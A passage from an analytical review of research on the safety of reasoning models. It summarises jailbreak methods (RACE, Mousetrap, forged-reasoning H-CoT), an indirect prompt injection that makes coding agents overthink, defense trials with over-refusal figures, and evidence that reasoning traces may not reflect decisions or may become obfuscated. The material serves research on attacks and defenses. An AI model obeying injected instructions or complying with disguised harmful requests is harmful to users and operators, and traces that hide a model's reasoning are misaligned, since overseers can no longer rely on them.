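The survey's second error is a wrong citation. It credits Zaremba and colleagues with finding that o3-mini is about 80% less vulnerable to direct injection than open-weight models, but they tested only models of the o1 family. The figure almost certainly comes from Zhou and colleagues, in whose results the drop from 34.69 to 7.65 is a 78% reduction.

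The same calculation for indirect injections gives 28%. This smaller advantage matters more for agents, which often read pages and files written by strangers.

### Jailbreaks

The survey's most striking figures come from multi-turn jailbreaks and jailbreaks that exploit the model's reasoning. RACE, a multi-turn attack that disguises a harmful request as a series of reasoning tasks, had success rates of up to 96%. Mousetrap, which wraps the request in a chain of puzzles, succeeded up to 98% of the time on models such as o1-mini and Claude Sonnet. H-CoT, which inserts forged reasoning, cut the refusal rate from 98% to below 2%.

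All of these attacks need only the ability to send messages, so they are the easiest in the survey to attempt. Figures given as "up to" are best results rather than typical ones, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The H-CoT figures probably do not apply to every model the survey names alongside them. R1, for example, gave safe responses to only about half of the harmful prompts in AirBench, so it is unlikely to have refused 98% of requests before the attack.

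In the last column of the table, jailbreaks succeeded about 11 points less often against R1 than against V3, and about 8 points less often against R1-70b than against Llama 3.3. These results are evidence against another claim by Wang and colleagues, that explicit reasoning makes models such as R1 and o1 easier to jailbreak than standard ones. Zhou and colleagues report that the reasoning models sometimes identified the danger in their traces and then gave a fairly safe answer. In other cases, a model identified the danger but followed the request anyway, took the attacker's disguised request at face value, or produced a trace that never mentioned safety.

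This result comes from one dataset, and the RT-LRM benchmark found reasoning models somewhat easier to attack on average. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreaks come from a general collection, whereas Mousetrap and H-CoT target reasoning. Reasoning may well help a model resist common jailbreaks while exposing it to new ones. The evidence does not support the survey's claim that visible reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak in general.

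### Visible and hidden reasoning

The survey repeatedly attributes these weaknesses to reasoning models exposing their reasoning. R1 shows its full trace and anyone can run it, but closed models expose much less. Kumar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens, partly because competitors could train their own models on them.

Most of the attacks do not require seeing the target's trace. The survey reports that Mousetrap and H-CoT worked on OpenAI's models, and Cui and colleagues used altered traces from R1 against o1 and o3-mini. Attackers can also develop an attack on an open-weight model first. When Kumar and colleagues optimized their planted text on R1 and then used it on o1, o1's reasoning grew 11.4-fold.

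The weakness lies in the reasoning, whether or not anyone can see it. A visible trace helps an attacker, who can study why an attempt failed and copy the model's style when forging reasoning. But hiding the trace makes the OverThink attack harder for users to notice, because the answer stays correct and they can't see the extra reasoning.

### Newer models

The 96% and 98% success rates are for models that developers have since replaced, so they are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The survey covers the February 2025 version of OverThink, but the current version adds models up to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

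The attack still works, and newer models spend more tokens on it. On one set of factual questions, o3-mini used about 2,200 reasoning tokens under attack and GPT-5 about 3,600, though both used about 560 without it. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,700 and Fable 5 used 3,900. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, its 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents per question. That is a small sum for one user, but a company that offers a chatbot free or for a flat fee pays it for every affected question. The experiments do not measure how many questions would be affected in practice.

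Kumar and colleagues also planted problems in the files that coding agents read. The agents' code still passed all its tests, but reasoning tokens rose about 4-fold in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, 1.1-fold to 2.8-fold in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and 10-fold to 13-fold in OpenCode running the open-weight Kimi K2.6. The researchers consider Claude Code the most robust of the three, but its other output grew roughly 2-fold to 4-fold because agents also wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. Reasoning tokens alone therefore understate the added computation.

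OverThink is an indirect prompt injection, so these results also show that agents running 2026 models still follow instructions in files written by strangers. The instructions were harmless apart from the expense. An agent that solves a planted puzzle might still refuse to leak a password, and testing that would require an instruction the model has reason to reject.

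## Trials of defenses

To test a defense, researchers measure a model's behavior, change the model or the system around it, and measure again. They need at least three results: how often the model gives harmful help, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how well it still solves problems. A defense can improve one result by worsening another, so a trial that leaves one out can mislead.

### Making examples of safe reasoning

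Three of the training methods in the survey start from requests paired with reasoning that handles them safely. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, left after a guard model filtered traces written by DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 has only 1,000, based on written safety policies and selected for quality. RealSafe-R1 has 15,000 traces, which R1 wrote under explicit instructions about when to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning then trains another model to reproduce the traces, in the hope that it will reason the same way about new requests.

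*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim et al., 2026) describes a later method that builds such examples from about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests in SafeChain. Each trace opens with the first sentence R1 wrote about the request, usually a restatement of it. GPT-4o then adds a sentence on whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the trace ends with a line saying that no further consideration is necessary; otherwise, the rest of R1's reasoning follows, and then the answer.

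In et al. added the middle step because the reasoning models they tested could recognize harmful requests almost perfectly when asked, yet often complied with them. One model, prompted to check for harm first, said that a sexist email would be unethical and then wrote it because the user had requested it.

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, relies less on imitation. Developers teach the model the text of safety rules, then use reinforcement learning to train it to reason about those rules before it responds. In principle, a model that applies a rule can handle a request unlike any it saw in training.

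Filtering out unsafe traces is not enough. Zhang, Loye and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had R1 respond (*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, 2025; published at ACL, July 2026). They kept 1,000 responses that a guard model rated safe and added 100 harmless requests. Training on these examples reduced attack success much less than they expected.

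The main cause was a pattern called weak vacillation, in which the trace rejects the harmful part of a request but goes back and forth over its harmless framing, such as whether to play a character specified in a jailbreak prompt. The share of traces with this pattern rose from 33% to 66% after filtering, because the guard model removed other faults but not this one. In a smaller trial, removing every other fault from the examples made no difference, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

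Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to R1 so that it would refuse at once in its traces. They also tried short traces from GPT-4o, traces that follow a fixed checklist of harms, and a stock refusal with no reasoning at all. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success is measured on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak, and reasoning is the average score on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

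| Training examples | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1's own safe responses | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1 with the RealSafe instructions | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1 with improved instructions | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short reasoning | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Checklist reasoning | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Refusal without reasoning | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

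Short traces and checklist traces worked about as well as long ones, so safe behavior doesn't seem to need long deliberation. The measured rates probably understate over-refusal, because they come from XSTest, which also supplied the 100 harmless requests used in training.

### Uneven gains and the safety tax

The survey reports that SafeChain makes models safer and preserves their reasoning, but Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found neither effect in *Beyond SFT*. They trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1 and the newer Qwen3-8B on several sets of examples. They also tried reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests, with a reward model that scored the reasoning trace and answer together.

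In the table, AttaQ is a safety score from 0 to 1, and the other columns are percentages. The AirBench column gives the share of harmful requests the model refused. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AirBench | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7B | None | 0.37 | 26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | SafeChain | 0.37 | 25 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
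| Distilled R1, 7B | STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 0.49 | 29 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 0.78 | 51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

SafeChain left the distilled model no safer and made Qwen3-8B less safe. Tests in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had mixed results. SafeChain cut the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks on the same distilled model from 66.6% to 27.5%, but on another set of harmful prompts it raised Qwen3-4B's non-refusal rate from 26.0% to 51.6%.

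The safety tax also varies. Training Qwen3-8B on examples derived from R2D lowered its AIME score by 14 points and raised its AttaQ score by only 0.02, while training it on STAR-1 did not lower its AIME score. The stock refusals that Zhang and colleagues tried caused the worst losses, cutting one model's programming score from 63.9% to 25.9% and another's mathematics score from 92.2% to 52.2%, perhaps because the models learned to skip their reasoning on ordinary problems too. These results suggest that better examples can avoid much of the tax, which Wang and colleagues present as a reason to look for defenses that leave the model unchanged.

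Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores, but its lead in reasoning is small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the distilled model's gain of 3.2 points equals about one problem. Jia and colleagues also didn't test over-refusal, and AirBench scores rise with every additional refusal.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured both attack success and over-refusal, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's attack success from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, however, STAR-1 lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% and raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%. None of the six training methods they tried reliably improved both rates. They chose harmless prompts that look dangerous, so a model would refuse far fewer everyday requests than these figures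 suggest. Still, much of what looks like better judgment in the other trials may be a greater readiness to refuse.

### More reasoning at the time of use

An operator can also change how much a model reasons without changing the model itself. Zaremba and colleagues asked o1-preview and o1-mini for different amounts of reasoning, without training them against the attacks. In the main experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

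Some attacks filled the prompt with examples of the mistake the attacker wanted. In others, a language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. The strongest attacks used the model's internals to optimize strings of numbers that take the place of words. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

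Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They still succeeded at the highest of five reasoning levels, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

The paper reports important exceptions, which the survey leaves out of its section on defenses. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, small increases in reasoning initially helped the attack, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the malicious instruction. More reasoning also did little against an attacker who reworded harmful requests to remove obvious bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. For example, an answer about online privacy may be acceptable even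 if the original request was about keeping suicide plans secret.

This limits what the mathematics results can show about everyday safety. Those tasks had an exact rule, and more reasoning helped the model apply it. More reasoning can't supply a missing rule or settle what an ambiguous one means.

Images altered to fool a model were another exception, as the largest amount of reasoning cut attack success only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) suggests that extra computation helps only if training has prepared the model for that kind of input.

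They tested this with an attacker who has the model's parameters and can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. They gave three versions of an image-reading model a correct description of each picture, repeated up to five times, with an instruction to trust the text. This raised the average number of steps a successful attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for a version with no training on attacked images, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for a version trained heavily on them.

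However, repeating a sentence is not reasoning. When the models reasoned about 200 altered pictures, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in the untrained version and by 9.5 and 11 points in the two trained versions. These gains are too similar to add much support.

### Skipping, shortening and steering the trace

SafeChain proposes three ways to control the length of the reasoning trace. ZeroThink makes the model answer with an empty trace, LessThink gives it a very short one, and MoreThink makes it continue when it would otherwise stop. Ri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four open-weight models, cutting traces short or blocking the marker that ends them. With more reasoning, most of the models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, but GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point changed little.

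This seems to conflict with the results for o1, but the tasks and models differ. Ri's team used realistic requests, where the model must judge what is harmful. The only model that refused more as it reasoned also came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's training may explain part of the difference.

Other methods insert text into the trace. SafePath, for example, starts it with "Let's think about safety first." This cut attack success on Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6% to 30.7%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

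### Guard models

Because a guard model is separate from the main model, it doesn't reduce the main model's reasoning ability. It can still block harmless requests, and it adds computation. Most guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are classifiers fine-tuned on examples of safe and unsafe text. A classifier outputs a label without explaining it.

GuardReasoner reasons about a text before labeling it. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples of such reasoning, then trained it on hard cases to prefer correct judgments over incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues write that this improves its accuracy, its performance on unfamiliar material and its ability to explain its decisions, but they give no figures. Figures would have been especially useful because the survey and GuardReasoner share a lead author.

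Weak vacillation shows one limit of guard models. The filter that Zhang and colleagues used was designed to check both traces and answers, but it assessed only whether each response was safe, not what a model would learn from it.

Filters can also be too specific to one attack. Chen and colleagues tested one that blocks improbable text. On the distilled 7B model, it cut the success rate of one attack, which adds strings of odd characters, from 48.5% to 17.2%. An attack that rewrites the request in fluent language succeeded 59.3% of the time without the filter and 60.5% with it.

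### Whether reasoning decides the outcome

Many of these defenses assume that a model uses its reasoning to decide whether to comply. Ri and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against this assumption. They recorded the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B at the first token of each model's reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these activations whether the final answer would be a refusal.

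The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen case that ends in refusal higher than one that ends in compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the first word did little better than guessing. The model's internal state therefore contained information about whether it would refuse, and this information became much easier to read as the model reached the end of the prompt.

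A second test measured how soon the outcome settles. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final responses from each cut trace. If q is the share of those eight that refuse, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q),

averaged over the traces. It is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. Seven refusals out of eight give 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. Since even one dissenting response gives 0.44, more than half of the cut traces must have led to unanimous responses.

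They also compared each model with its reasoning on and off, sampling 32 responses per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model improved on both safety and over-refusal. Three became more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B refused more.

The four models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may use their reasoning differently. The first-token pattern also appeared in Qwen3-32B, but that model is still small compared with the leading models of 2026.

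Predictability also doesn't prove that reasoning has no effect. An observer could predict that eight people doing the same sum will probably agree, but each of them may still need to work it out. In the on-off test, reasoning changed the outcome for up to 30% of prompts, though not reliably for the better.

Chen and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that a model should decide whether to refuse a request before it starts reasoning. They found that distilled R1 models were much safer with reasoning turned off. Their method, PreSafe, trains a small classifier to copy a safer model's decisions to refuse or comply. PreSafe then uses the classifier's estimates to train the reasoning model's internal representation of the prompt, averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason as usual about the rest. The classifier isn't needed after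 training.

PreSafe cut the success rate of attacks that rewrite the request in fluent language from 44–69% to at most 3.7% across six models. Its training data included many styles of attack, which probably helped. Chen's team and Ri's team both locate much of the safety decision before the visible reasoning. Chen's team strengthens that early decision, while Ri's team wants training that makes the later reasoning influence the outcome. An early decision takes little compute and is hard to overturn by argument, but it may work better for obvious cases than for requests whose danger becomes clear only after some thought.

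### Inspecting and correcting traces

Under their third open problem, Wang and colleagues expect experts' feedback on traces to correct biases and bring models closer to people's values. This assumes that the trace shows what drives the answer. The hint tests described earlier cast doubt on that, and Zhang and colleagues found cases where a model concluded in its trace that it should refuse, then gave a harmful answer.

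Ri and colleagues tested the connection between the reasoning trace and the final response sentence by sentence. They looked for places where a trace shifted from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse, and sampled 100 final responses from the trace before and after each shift. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect. The outcome had usually been settled before the passages that an expert would read as deliberation. Of the shifts that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

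Reading a model's reasoning trace may be more informative when the problem is hard. Ri's team cites two 2026 studies, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues, which found that a model's answer to an easy question can often be decoded from its internal state near the start of its reasoning. The effect was much weaker for harder questions. An expert may therefore learn more from a trace about a difficult diagnosis than from one about a plain request for something dangerous.

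Correcting a trace may change the model's answer even if the original trace was a poor guide to its decision. SafePath's opening sentence changed many outcomes, and the experiments with false digits showed that some models adopt errors placed in their reasoning. An expert who fixes a wrong dose in a trace could well change the answer, but would have to generate the answer again to check that the correction worked.

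Training a model on such corrections, by rewarding traces that experts approve of, may also teach it to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that this kind of training can promote obfuscation, which would make the traces less useful to the experts who inspect them.
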